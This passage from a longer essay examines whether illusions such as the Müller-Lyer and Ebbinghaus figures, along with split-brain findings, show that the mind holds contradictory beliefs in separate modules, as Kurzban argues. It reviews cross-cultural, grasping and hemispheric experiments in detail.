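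None of this shows that the illusion is equally strong everywhere, and the 1960s data on that question have serious problems. Segall's team excluded people whose answers seemed confused or biased, in some samples more than half of them. One ground for exclusion was choosing the line with reversed arrowheads every time, which someone very prone to the illusion would also do. With everyone included, the Zulu score moves closer to the Western ones. One experimenter admitted an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers. The link between carpentered surroundings and susceptibility is also weak. Segall's team recorded that only the Zulu and the San lived in round houses, and South African mineworkers, who spent their days among rails and straight tunnels, were among the least susceptible. In an earlier study by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, forest-dwelling groups in India showed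 a stronger illusion than the English.

McCauley and Henrich argued that mistranslated instructions couldn't explain the pattern, because African farming peoples with very different languages gave similar results. This is a good reply if the translation errors were random, but a weaker one if working through interpreters tends to distort scores in the same direction everywhere, since only the Western samples avoided that problem.

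### New evidence from Namibia

Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, challenged Amir and Firestone's conclusion. They tested a range of other illusions on people in Britain and the United States and on people in a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages, and reported profound differences. These included differences in the café wall illusion, where parallel lines look tilted, and in shapes that people complete when part is missing. According to *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, villagers often failed to see what was obvious to the British and Americans, and the reverse also happened.

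The most striking results concern the Coffer illusion, a pattern of black and white lines in which people can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 per cent of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba people from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first. According to blue News (2025), 48 per cent of the villagers saw only circles, and none of the British or American participants did.

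The Coffer result is less damaging to Amir and Firestone's argument than it seems, because both shapes really are in the pattern. Neither group is making a mistake, and the groups may differ in which parts of the picture they attend to. Amir and Firestone already thought cultures were likely to differ in attention. The café wall result is harder to explain this way. Linnell and colleagues (2018) similarly found that experience of city life alters illusions about how light or dark a surface looks.

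But findings about one illusion may not carry over to another. *Acute technostress, schizotypal traits, and visual illusion perception in the general population* cites an analysis of 17 illusions in which the strength of the Müller-Lyer varied across people separately from the strength of three other well-known illusions. The Namibian work makes it likely that upbringing affects some of what people see, but it doesn't support the claim that the Müller-Lyer illusion is a product of Western buildings.

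Researchers in Chennai tested 22 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, on 66 adults who couldn't read, 30 with little schooling and 62 with at least ten years of it, and found that literacy made no difference (PsyPost, *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*). Training in reading medical scans may make a small difference. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers with 107 students. When the two lines differed by 4 to 20 per cent and the arrowheads were set to make the shorter one look longer, the experts did no better than the students. When the lines differed by 28 or 36 per cent, the experts were right 96 per cent of the time and the students 87 per cent. Neither years in the job nor the number of scans viewed each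 day predicted the experts' performance, which counts somewhat against practice as the explanation for their advantage.

Much of this dispute makes little difference to the argument about modules. Fodor needed everyone to see the illusion because he wanted perception to give rival scientists common ground. Encapsulation requires only that people can't change what they see by changing their beliefs. McCauley and Henrich admit that their evidence doesn't show even slow change in adults, and they compare vision to the sounds of a language. People who grow up speaking only Japanese struggle to hear the English *r* and *l* as different, and telling them about the difference doesn't fix this. Childhood experience can therefore shape a system that is largely unaffected by what the adult believes.

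### Does persistence show that vision is encapsulated?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum denies that experiences of illusions can settle whether the mind is modular. *Modularist explanations of experience and other illusions* describes a module as a private store of information together with procedures for combining that store with input from the senses. People are not aware of these procedures, and the conscious look of a thing comes after they have finished. So a change in how something looks could come from a change in the module's workings or from something that happened to its output later. For example, a yellow-rumped warbler may look different to someone who has learned to identify it, but it doesn't follow that the visual module now processes the light differently.

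The output may also never become conscious. Mandelbaum cites experiments in which people categorise images shown for only 13 milliseconds without being aware of having seen anything. What people say about two lines also depends partly on how willing they are to give one answer rather than the other. Experimenters can shift people's answers about the Müller-Lyer figure without changing how well they can tell the lengths apart.

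This is a good objection to arguments *against* modules. Does it do equal damage to arguments for them? Let *x* be the drawing and *k* the person's knowledge that the lines are equal. Write *f* for the module's processing and *g* for whatever turns its output into an experience *E*. Then

*E* = *g*(*f*(*x*, *k*), *k*).

If *E* changes when *k* changes, the cause could be in *f* or in *g*, and looking harder at the drawing won't reveal which. But if *E* stays the same whatever *k* is, the simplest explanation is that neither *f* nor *g* uses *k*. Both could use it with effects that cancel out, though nobody has given a reason to expect that. Mandelbaum allows in a footnote that the illusion's persistence might support encapsulation as the best explanation, but he doubts the inference is strong. He points out that beliefs can also persist despite contrary evidence, and he doesn't attribute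 that to modules.

His doubt about encapsulation in general seems right. The illusion shows that one process doesn't use one fact, but not that vision can't use anything the person knows. Cases where knowledge does seem to affect what people see can help show how far the restriction extends.

### Hidden pictures and backward speech

Kurzban grants that being told what to look or listen for can sometimes change what people perceive. In a well-known photograph, a Dalmatian sniffs the ground among patches of light and shadow. Most people see only black blotches at first, but once someone tells them to look for a dog, they see it, and it is hard to stop seeing it. Similarly, recorded speech played backwards sounds like gibberish until someone suggests what words to listen for, and then the words seem to be there.

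Critics of modularity count the Dalmatian as cognitive penetration because knowledge changes the experience. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that no claim of cognitive penetration had yet survived scrutiny. They attributed the reported effects of belief and desire on perception to other sources, such as shifts of attention, changes in judgement or people guessing what the experimenter wanted. Their commentators disagreed, some sharply. Vinson and colleagues pointed to drawings like the Necker cube, a wire cube in which either of two faces can seem to be at the front. Attending to a different part of the drawing can switch which face seems to be in front. Defenders of modules answer that this is like moving the eyes, because it changes the input, which vision then processes as usual.

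That answer is convincing for the Necker cube. It is less clearly enough for the Dalmatian, because people can stare at the right blotches for some time without seeing a dog. The suggestion "dog" seems to supply a shape to look for as well as a place to look. Fodor had another possible reply, because he allowed a module to contain its own information about its subject. He used this to explain why people hear a speech sound that a cough has covered up. He thought the language system itself supplied the missing sound. The words that someone suggests for a backward recording might work in the same way.

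The risk in this reply is that if any knowledge that affects perception can be said to have been inside the module all along, no experiment could count against encapsulation. McCauley and Henrich complain that Fodor's exceptions kept accumulating, and say they would have liked a list of the principles behind them in advance.

Firestone's experiment avoids this complaint, because its result could have contradicted the theory. From a suitable distance, readers may see *w##t* as a real word such as *went* or *west*. Firestone put it into a sentence twice, where the meaning called first for *went* and then for *wart*. If knowledge of what makes sense could fill the gaps, the two instances should have looked different. Instead, people reported reading "She west to the doctor for a west on her foot", even though they knew the sentence was absurd.

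Knowledge can help people find a dog, but it doesn't always correct a misread word, and it doesn't make the Müller-Lyer lines look equal. The last two results are hard to explain if vision uses everything the person knows, and the first is somewhat hard to explain if vision uses none of it. Vision probably uses hints about where to look and what shape to try, but not conclusions such as "these two lengths are equal". That would still be an important kind of encapsulation, but the mind would be far from a set of fully isolated modules.

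### Is the look a belief?

Even if vision does ignore the ruler, Kurzban gets two contradictory beliefs only if the look of the lines is itself a belief. Fodor, whose work supplied the earlier claims, thought that it was not. He distinguished observation, the fixed output of the perceptual modules, from how we form perceptual beliefs, when the rest of the mind weighs that output against everything else the person knows. Daniel Kahneman, who divides thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, writes of the same illusion, "You have chosen to believe the measurement". He says that System 1 keeps producing the impression, which people can learn to distrust.

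One way to test whether the illusory appearance is a belief is to see whether people reason and act on it. Someone who believes that the left-hand plank is longer will pick it to bridge the wider gap, and will infer that it weighs more if the planks are otherwise alike. A person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines doesn't reason or act this way on how they look. If asked to cut a piece of wood to match, they use the measurement. They can also say without contradiction that the lines look different but are the same length.

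Castillo Rodriguez, DeNavas and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in perceived separation in the Müller-Lyer Illusion are non-functional*, found that the illusion has limited effects even within vision. If the visual system works out speed from apparent distance, something that crosses two gaps in the same time should look faster in the gap that looks wider. But the illusion did not affect perceived speed. This is a conference poster about one kind of judgement, so the evidence is limited. Still, a representation that neighbouring processes don't rely on is unlikely to be a belief.

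However, the guppies acted on the illusion, and so do people who have never heard of it. Someone who sees the figure for the first time believes that one line is longer. The percept therefore looks like a belief that persists after the lines are measured, as the old theory that perceiving is partly believing would imply.

The behaviour fits a simpler description, though. People usually accept what they see, but not when they have a good reason to doubt it. They treat a thermometer the same way. Somebody who learns that a thermometer reads ten degrees too high no longer believes that the room is at 30 degrees when the dial reads 30. They have only one belief about the temperature, and it differs from the reading.

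Kurzban could reply that the visual system, unlike a thermometer, is part of the person. He could also define a belief as any representation that a mental mechanism produces. That definition makes the third claim true, but the claim then means only that mechanisms in one mind can represent the same thing differently, which Fodor accepted. The definition also makes the illusion a poor model of self-deception. In Kurzban's account of self-deception, the part that talks lacks the accurate information, but a person looking at the Müller-Lyer figure can talk about the measurement and the appearance equally well.

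### Illusions from sound inference

None of this explains why a single sensible mind would have illusions in the first place. Part of the answer is that an inference can be a good one and still give a false result. Suppose that a line in the eye could come from a 1-metre rail nearby or from a 1.5-metre rail further away. Suppose also that in everyday scenes the longer rail is responsible 60 per cent of the time when the ends look like reversed arrowheads, and 30 per cent of the time when they look like ordinary ones. The estimates with the smallest average squared error are then

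0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.30 metres for reversed arrowheads,

0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15 metres for ordinary ones.

A visual system that always gave these answers would do as well as possible over a lifetime of looking at rails, but it would judge one of two equal lines on paper to be 13 per cent longer than the other. The percentages are invented, but Howe and Purves found a real tendency in this direction. Averaging over the whole figure could be sensible for a similar reason. If a measurement of one part of a thing is unreliable, the size of the whole is useful evidence, because long things tend to have long parts. That would apply to touch as well as vision.

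The ventriloquist's trick works on the same principle. People who hear a sound while a light flashes somewhere else tend to place the sound too close to the light. If vision locates things to within about 1 degree and hearing to within about 3, and their errors are independent, the best combined estimate gives vision nine times the weight. With the flash at 0 degrees and the sound at 10, that estimate is 1 degree, which is accurate only if the light and the sound have one source. Dolan (2026), in *Musicians are less prone to the ventriloquism illusion, study finds*, reports that musicians are less susceptible, possibly because they are less inclined to assume a common source. Hertzmann (2025), in *Lossy processing principles in 2D and 3D vision*, explains other illusions in a related way. Vision discards information that would be redundant in a consistent world, so it makes errors when a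 picture or an experimenter breaks that consistency.

Good general assumptions explain why the illusion occurs, but not why it persists after the person has measured the lines. A system that was certain the lines were equal, and used that fact to estimate their lengths, would give equal estimates. So defenders of modules are right that the process that estimates length doesn't use everything the person knows.

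Even a single reasoner might want to keep its particular expectations from changing what it sees. Suppose your friend has told you she may be in town, so you think the odds are 4 to 1 that the woman across the street is her. The woman's face, considered alone, favours your friend by 2 to 1, so the combined odds are 8 to 1. If your expectation had already changed how the face looked, so that it seemed to favour her by 8 to 1, combining it with what she had told you would give 32 to 1, and you would have counted her message twice. Keeping particular expectations out of perception avoids this error and lets you use sight to check your beliefs. Perception still needs general assumptions about scenes, because without them the light reaching the eye wouldn't determine any length.

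On this account, vision is at least partly encapsulated, but the person is still a single believer who treats the percept as evidence and overrules it when a ruler provides better evidence. Kurzban's case would be stronger if the mistaken and accurate representations controlled different parts of a person's behavior at the same time, without the person choosing between them.

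## The Ebbinghaus illusion: judging a disc's size and reaching for it

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc in a ring of large circles looks smaller than an identical disc in a ring of small circles. For a disc about 30 millimetres wide, the apparent difference is usually one to three millimetres.

The illusion bears on Kurzban's argument because people can pick the discs up. When someone reaches for a small object, the finger and thumb open wider than the object and then close on it. The widest opening occurs about three quarters of the way through the movement, before the hand touches anything, and it increases with the size of the object, so it gives an estimate of the size that is guiding the hand. If the grip matched a disc's true size while the person sincerely said that the disc looked bigger than its twin, that would be the kind of case Kurzban needs.

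### One visual system for seeing and another for reaching

The psychologists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale's theory predicted this. Visual signals leave the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, by two main routes. The ventral stream runs down towards the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs up towards the parietal lobe. Few people dispute the anatomy. Milner and Goodale claim that the ventral stream produces conscious perception, while the dorsal stream guides movements as they happen. Henke (2024), in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, illustrates this with reaching for a mug. The ventral stream lets you notice the mug and decide to drink from it, and the dorsal stream sets the angles of your joints and the opening of your hand.

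They argue that the two jobs need different information. Recognising a mug is easier if you know how it compares with the things around it, and that information should stay the same as you move about. To grasp the mug, you need its actual size and its position relative to your hand, and both go out of date within moments. A system that judges by comparison will therefore be prone to the Ebbinghaus illusion, but one that measures the disc to guide the fingers shouldn't be.

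Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, tested this with thin discs on a board with two printed rings of circles. For each participant, they first found two discs of different sizes that looked equal when the larger one lay among the large circles. Each trial used either such a pair or two equal discs, which looked different. Half the participants had to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same and the right disc if they looked different. The other half did the reverse. In a single movement, the choice of disc showed whether the discs looked equal to the person, and the grip showed what size was guiding the hand.

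People chose a disc according to the illusion, but their grip depended mostly on the disc's true size. Aglioti and colleagues concluded that skilled movements are calibrated by separate visual processes that operate outside conscious experience.

### How much did the illusion affect the hand?

The illusion did affect the grip in that experiment, by 1.6 millimetres, more than four times the standard error. *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, by Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, lists this result with five others from similar displays, and the effects on grip in all six range from 0.95 to 1.6 millimetres. A 1998 study by Haffenden and Goodale, which supporters of the theory often cite, found an effect of 1.0 millimetre with a standard error of 0.47, so the true effect could have been anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 2 millimetres.

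So the illusion does affect the hand, and defenders of the theory can claim only that it affects grip less than judgement. Volker Franz and Karl Gegenfurtner disputed even that in a 2008 review. They pointed out that the effects on grip hardly varied between studies, whereas the effects on judgement varied a lot, and they attributed that variation to how researchers had measured judgement.

One problem with the 1995 study was that people judged the discs by comparing them directly but reached for only one. Franz, Gegenfurtner and colleagues found in *Grasping Visual Illusions* (2000) that the illusion affected judgements and grasping equally once the tasks matched. When people compare two discs directly, the illusion is about 50 per cent larger than the sum of its effects when they compare each disc separately with a neutral one. That increase is roughly the difference between judging and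 grasping that Aglioti and colleagues had found.

Haffenden and Goodale avoided direct comparison by using manual estimation, in which people show how big a disc looks by holding their finger and thumb that far apart. People estimate one disc at a time, with the same fingers they use to grasp it, but they exaggerate differences in size. In that study, people held their fingers about 1.6 millimetres further apart when a disc was really 1 millimetre wider. An illusion that makes a disc look 1 millimetre wider should be exaggerated in the same way, so researchers need to divide the measured effect by this exaggeration factor.

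If *i* is the raw effect of the illusion on a response and *s* is the slope, meaning how much the response changes for each millimetre of real change, the corrected effect is *i* / *s*. Kopiske and colleagues' data on grip make a good example. The average grip was 66.48 millimetres for a 28-millimetre disc and 70.16 for a 32-millimetre disc, so

*s* = (70.16 − 66.48) / 4 = 0.92.

The grip was also 1.15 millimetres wider in the usual display with small circles than in the one with large circles. Dividing by the grip's slope of 0.92 gives a corrected effect of 1.25 millimetres, or about 4 per cent of the disc's width. In the same study, manual estimates made without sight of the hand had a slope of 1.60, so an illusion of the same strength would change them by 1.25 × 1.60 = 2 millimetres. Comparing 2 millimetres with 1.15 would make the hand seem to resist over 40 per cent of the illusion,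 even though the illusion is equally strong in both measures.

The correction assumes that people exaggerate apparent differences as much as real ones. That is plausible, since the person showing the size can't tell the two apart. Goodale's group questioned the procedure for years but now uses it.

### Do the circles act as obstacles?

Haffenden, Schiff and Goodale proposed another explanation for the effect on grip. In the usual display, the gap between the disc and the large circles is about as wide as a finger, while the gap to the small circles is only a few millimetres. People might treat the printed circles as obstacles, fitting their fingers inside the ring of large circles but opening their hand wide enough to clear the ring of small ones. Their grip would then change in the same direction as the illusion, but for an unrelated reason. In 2001 Haffenden and colleagues reported that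 the effect on grip disappeared when the gaps were equal. Franz and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2003 with more people and an extra display, and found that the effect remained.

Kopiske and colleagues tried to settle this in a 2016 study. The journal reviewed and accepted their design before they collected any data, and at least one reviewer strongly supported the two-systems theory. Laboratories in Parma, Aberdeen, Erlangen and Hamburg each tested 36 people, 144 in all. The participants wore glasses that turned opaque once the hand had moved 20 millimetres, so they couldn't correct their grip by watching it. Each display had one disc in one ring of circles, and the experimenters varied the size of the circles and their distance from the disc separately.

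| Circles in the ring | Gap between disc and ring | Average widest grip |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3–5 mm | 69.12 mm |
| Small | 11–13 mm | 68.53 mm |
| Large | 3–5 mm | 68.03 mm |
| Large | 11–13 mm | 67.97 mm |

If the circles act as obstacles, the two displays with narrow gaps should produce the widest grips. Instead, small circles produced a wider grip than large ones at both gaps. The most informative comparison is between small circles with a wide gap and large circles with a narrow one, because the two explanations predict opposite results. The grip was half a millimetre wider with the small circles, as expected if the illusion affects grip (*p* = 0.008).

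After the slope correction, the illusion affected grip about as much as it affected the three measures of judgement. Only one of nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

The study also used pairs of discs that looked almost equal but measured 30.63 and 29.48 millimetres on average. If the grip followed real size, it should have differed between the two discs by about 0.92 × 1.15 = 1.06 millimetres. It differed by about 0.3 millimetres, roughly what the slight difference people could still see would predict. The data were over 400 times as likely if the grip followed apparent size as if it followed real size.

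If judging and grasping use the same estimate of size, people who see a stronger illusion should also show a stronger effect in their grip. The correlations between the two effects were mostly positive but small, and only five of nine were statistically significant. This is weak evidence for or against a shared estimate, because grip varies so much from one reach to the next that even a perfect link would produce only a modest correlation.

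### The defenders' reply

According to Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, Whitwell and Goodale accepted in their 2016 response that a single ring affects grip about as much as judgement, and that obstacles don't explain this. But they objected that only a display with two rings side by side, like the one in 1995, can test the theory. Kopiske and colleagues pointed out that Goodale's group had itself used single rings in 2001 and called the result compelling evidence for the theory. It is also hard to see why the theory would make this distinction, since it implies that the hand should resist illusions that depend on an object's surroundings, and a single ring is part of the surroundings.

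The defenders then produced new evidence in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2022), which used two rings and the 1995 rule and tracked where people looked. Some critics had suggested that people look back and forth between the discs when they judge them but only at the target when they reach, which would weaken the illusion's effect on the hand. The study found that people looked at the target about as much when reaching as when showing its size with their fingers. Yet the finger estimates showed the illusion at about full strength, and the grip showed no significant effect, even after the slope correction.

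Neither exaggerated finger estimates nor where people were looking can explain this. But the main statistical tests have 18 degrees of freedom, which implies data from only 19 people. Earlier studies with two rings also found effects on grip of 1.0 and 1.6 millimetres, so the number of rings can't be the whole explanation. For single rings, the much larger preregistered study deserves more weight. For two rings, the question is still open, and a preregistered study of the same size would help a lot.

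Some researchers have proposed other explanations of the conflicting results. Chen, Zhang and Saunders, in *Dual Processes Underlie the Effect of the Ebbinghaüs Illusion*, varied how densely the circles were packed, and concluded that the illusion and obstacle avoidance both affect grip. Jeroen Smeets and colleagues, in *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* (2020), found an illusion that changed judgements of size by about 10 per cent but had no effect on grip. They suggested that people grasp an object by moving each finger to a position on it, without using an estimate of its size. On this account, the Ebbinghaus illusion affects grip because it also changes where the edges seem to be, which most size illusions don't do.

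Goodale's side now relies more on other illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, a background drawing can make the smaller of two objects look larger. Ganel and Goodale (2024), in *Revisiting the effect of visual illusions on grasping*, say that the grip still reflects the real difference in size. But Bruno and Uccelli (2024), in *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing*, found that the effect on grip can depend on the details of the task. People saw or felt one ball and then grasped another. Depending on the conditions, the first ball affected the grip in the usual direction, in the opposite direction or not at all. The main experiment had only ten participants, including Bruno and Uccelli themselves, but a repeat of the surprising conditions with ten more people gave similar results.

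### Two representations or two systems?

Henke thinks the illusions, taken together, strongly support two representations but only moderately support two systems, because one system could produce an estimate for judging and a different estimate for moving. In his view, a single solid difference between any illusion's effects on judgment and on movement would be enough to establish two representations, and some differences have held up.

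His best example is the hollow mask, which looks like a face that sticks out. In a 2006 experiment by Króliczak and colleagues, people drew the position of a small magnet on the mask as if the face stuck out, but when they flicked at the magnet, their hands went to about its true distance. In another illusion, an off-centre frame changes where a target seems to be but has much less effect on where people point.

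The philosopher Thor Grünbaum objects that such results could come from a single representation that judging and moving use differently. For the discs, judging might use size while grasping uses the positions of the edges. Henke replies that this approach needs a new explanation for each combination of illusion and task, while two representations explain them all. I think Henke's case is strongest here, because edge positions can't explain why pointing resists an illusion of position.

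### Patients who can grasp but not judge

The two-systems theory came from studies of people with brain damage, which are still its best support. Carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the ventral stream of a woman known as DF. She couldn't tell a square block from an oblong one, or show a block's width with her fingers. But when she reached for a block, her grip widened in proportion to its width. Another patient, AT, had damage mainly in the posterior parietal cortex, which belongs to the dorsal stream. AT perceived objects normally but grasped them badly. Each patient did better than the other on one of the two tasks, a crossover double dissociation that different degrees of damage to a single visual system couldn't produce.

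Critics have weakened this evidence without overturning it. Himmelbach and colleagues compared DF with a larger group of healthy people in 2012 and argued that her movements were less normal than the early reports suggested. In the same year, Thomas Schenk found that her grip stopped matching the blocks' widths when she reached for their mirror images and there was nothing there to touch. He suggested that she had been relying on touch. Whitwell and colleagues replied in 2014 that her grip still matched the visible block when the object she touched was always the same width. She couldn't have learned the visible block's width by touch, so some visual information about size that she can't report seems to guide her hand.

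This shows that one person can have information that guides movement but not speech. DF can't tell how wide the block is, but she has no false belief about its width, so her case doesn't show that she has contradictory beliefs.

### What the eye and the hand share

Even if there are two visual systems, they share a good deal of information. Both receive signals from the primary visual cortex, and Henke reports some evidence that illusions that arise there affect movement more than those that arise later. Knowledge of an object can also affect how people grasp it. AT grasped familiar objects, such as a lipstick, better than plain shapes of the same size, and McIntosh and Lashley found in 2008 that the usual size of a familiar matchbox influences how healthy people reach for it.

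For the single ring, the best evidence suggests that judging and grasping use the same estimate of size, or at least estimates with the same error. We would expect this if specialised mechanisms share their results. The error hardly hinders grasping, because the fingers open much wider than the disc.

If Whitwell and colleagues are right about two rings, though, a person would sincerely say that two equal discs differ in size while opening the hand by the same amount for each. This comes closer to what Kurzban needs than the arrowheads did, because the accurate information guides behaviour and the person can't report it. But that information affects only the grip. In the 1995 experiment, people chose which disc to pick up by how the discs looked. If the accurate size had been a belief in the ordinary sense, it should have affected that choice as well as the width of the grip.

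## Split-brain patients: what happens when the hemispheres are disconnected

Brain surgery can separate what people say from what their hands do far more clearly than the Ebbinghaus illusion does. Since the 1940s, surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to make it harder for seizures to spread. The operation is now rare. Most of these split-brain patients behave normally afterwards and say they feel unchanged. Joseph Bogen, who performed the surgery in the 1960s, remarked on their "social ordinariness". In the same decade, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga devised tests that showed what the operation had changed.

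### Sending a picture to one hemisphere

A picture shown to the left of the point of gaze goes first to the right hemisphere, and one shown to the right goes first to the left hemisphere. Light from the left falls on the right half of both retinas, and the nerve fibres from there lead to the right hemisphere. The same arrangement holds in reverse for light from the right. Covering one eye doesn't confine a picture to one hemisphere, because each eye sees both sides of a scene. In an intact brain, the corpus callosum then passes the information to the other hemisphere.

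Sperry had already cut the corpus callosum in cats and monkeys. He also cut the crossing of their optic nerves, so that each eye supplied only one hemisphere. Surgeons left this crossing intact in people, so each eye still supplied both hemispheres. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020) explain in *A little history goes a long way* how Gazzaniga was still able to show things to one hemisphere at a time. The patient looks at a fixed point, and a word or picture appears to one side of it for about a quarter of a second, which is too short for the eyes to move there.

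In a split-brain patient, each response depends mainly on one hemisphere. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand.

*Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) describes one of Sperry's trials, in which the word "key" appeared on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient said that she had seen "ring" and denied seeing another word. She then had to find the object by touch with her left hand, which she couldn't see, and she picked out a key, although a ring and a keyring were also there. When the experimenter asked what she had picked, she said it was a ring.

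This result is much closer to the evidence Kurzban needs than the result with the discs was. Accurate information guided the patient's hand while she sincerely said something false about the same object. That information also did more than set the width of a grip, because she had to understand the word "key" and know what keys are like to find one by feel.

### The chicken claw and the snow scene

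In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Gazzaniga describes a trial he ran with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a picture of a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a picture of a snowy scene to his right. The patient then pointed with each hand to the most suitable of four cards. His right hand chose a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, to go with the snow. Gazzaniga and LeDoux then asked him why he had made these choices.

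When Gazzaniga and LeDoux asked why the patient's left hand was pointing to the shovel, he immediately answered that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* points out that we would expect him to explain the chicken but not the shovel, since the hemisphere that controls speech had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga calls the mechanism behind such answers the interpreter. In another test, the instruction "stand up" went to the right hemisphere of a patient known as P.S. He stood up, and when the experimenter asked why, he said he had needed to stretch.

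In his book, Kurzban says it is a mistake to ask what "the patient" believed in the claw and shovel experiment. He thinks the left hemisphere had some beliefs and the right had others, and that once we know both sets and how they affect behaviour, there is nothing more to find out. He also uses the chicken shed story as a model for the press secretary, the part of the mind that explains decisions it didn't make.

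Kurzban's press secretary model fits in one respect, because the patient gave a confident explanation without knowing the real cause. But the press secretary's job is partly to make a good impression on others, and saying that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed did not make the patient look better. A bystander who had seen the claw but not the snow might have guessed the same thing. The patient's mistake was to treat a guess as something he knew. People usually know why they have just pointed at something, so even a system that aimed only to explain one's own actions accurately could make this mistake after the surgery.

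The hemispheres are also unlike Kurzban's modules. In another of Gazzaniga's tests, the words "fire" and "arm" both went to the right hemisphere, and the patient's left hand drew a rifle. When "sky" went to one hemisphere and "scraper" to the other, the patient drew a sky and a scraper but no tall building. The patient combined the two words only when they went to the same hemisphere. If the patient is two believers, each uses a common stock of information for many different tasks, which makes it more like a unitary agent than a mechanism with one job.

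### Does the right hemisphere have its own opinions?

Most right hemispheres have too little language to answer questions about themselves, but the split-brain patient P.S. was an exception. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) report in *A Divided Mind* that he could answer questions put to his right hemisphere by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. The experimenter read each question aloud with a gap in it and flashed the missing words only in his left visual field. He couldn't name these words, so they hadn't reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech. Asked who he was, he spelled "Paul". He correctly gave the next day as Sunday, and named the actor who played Fonzie on television as his favourite person. Asked which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he often said aloud that he would be a draughtsman.

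The answers about jobs are weaker evidence than they seem, because a boy with an intact brain could easily give both. Experimenters asked his right hemisphere what job he would pick if he had the choice, which invites a daydream. When an experimenter asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living, he replied, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess."

Comparing ratings gives better evidence, because both hemispheres received the same words. Each of P.S.'s hemispheres rated 16 words from good to bad, and the right's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. A month later, with a different scale and mostly different words, the two hemispheres gave identical ratings to 12 of 16. P.S. was difficult to manage on the first test day and calm on the second, but two days are too few to establish a link between his behavior and the hemispheres' agreement. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga warn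 that the case shows what is possible, not what is normal.

### Evidence against a complete split

For decades, the textbook view was that split-brain patients could respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or by speaking. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. The tests included saying whether an object had appeared, showing where, and naming it, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017).

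The patients could tell that something had appeared anywhere in view, whether they answered with either hand or in words. They also did much better than chance on its location, orientation and identity. How they answered made no difference even when they were confident, which suggests that they weren't just guessing about things they hadn't consciously seen. But they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides of their view. Oxford University Press' *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017) summarises Pinto's interpretation that one agent sees the whole scene and controls the whole body, but doesn't combine the information from the two sides.

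Pinto and one of his main critics, the neurologist Lukas Volz, then wrote a review with ten other researchers, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that every patient tested so far can detect and locate things on both sides. The early patients who said they had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify or name it. That weakens the textbook account, but it doesn't account for the patient who held a key and called it a ring.

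The review concludes that perception is largely divided, while the choice and control of responses are largely unified under certain conditions. One patient was better at matching pictures to other pictures when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. It made no difference whether the patient answered by hand or in speech. Some perception still spans both sides. Patients can judge whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended, and they can see movement when a dot on one side follows a dot on the other.

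De Haan and colleagues don't think this settles how many conscious agents there are. Two agents might coordinate their responses, or one might have an unintegrated experience, like watching a film with the sound out of sync. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options by imagining something, and using brain scans to read the choice from each hemisphere. Two independent agents with no favourites would agree on about 10 of 40 trials, while for a single agent the two readings should match nearly every time.

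The experiment would have to allow for shared habits. If each hemisphere chose the same favourite option 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent, they would agree on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52 per cent of trials without any communication. The experiment would need to measure each hemisphere's preferences as well as how often the two agree.

### How divided hemispheres might cooperate

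Some of the unity probably comes from nerve connections deep in the brain, which the surgery doesn't touch. For example, the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information to both. These connections may carry simple information, such as where something is, better than complex information.

Another explanation is that the information doesn't need to cross. Each hemisphere has some control over both arms, especially the upper parts, so the hemisphere that saw an object may be able to point to it with either hand. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, use this to explain some apparent exchanges of ideas between the hemispheres. A patient called J.W. received "bow" in one hemisphere and "arrow" in the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when the words were "hot" and "dog",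 the hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never a hot dog. They conclude that the two hemispheres controlled the same hand in turn. Shared control of the arms can't explain how patients talk about things seen on the left, because in most patients only the left hemisphere can speak.

The hemispheres may also exchange information through the body, which researchers call cross-cueing. One hemisphere could slightly move the eyes or face, and the other could use that movement to locate an object. One patient, L.B., could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

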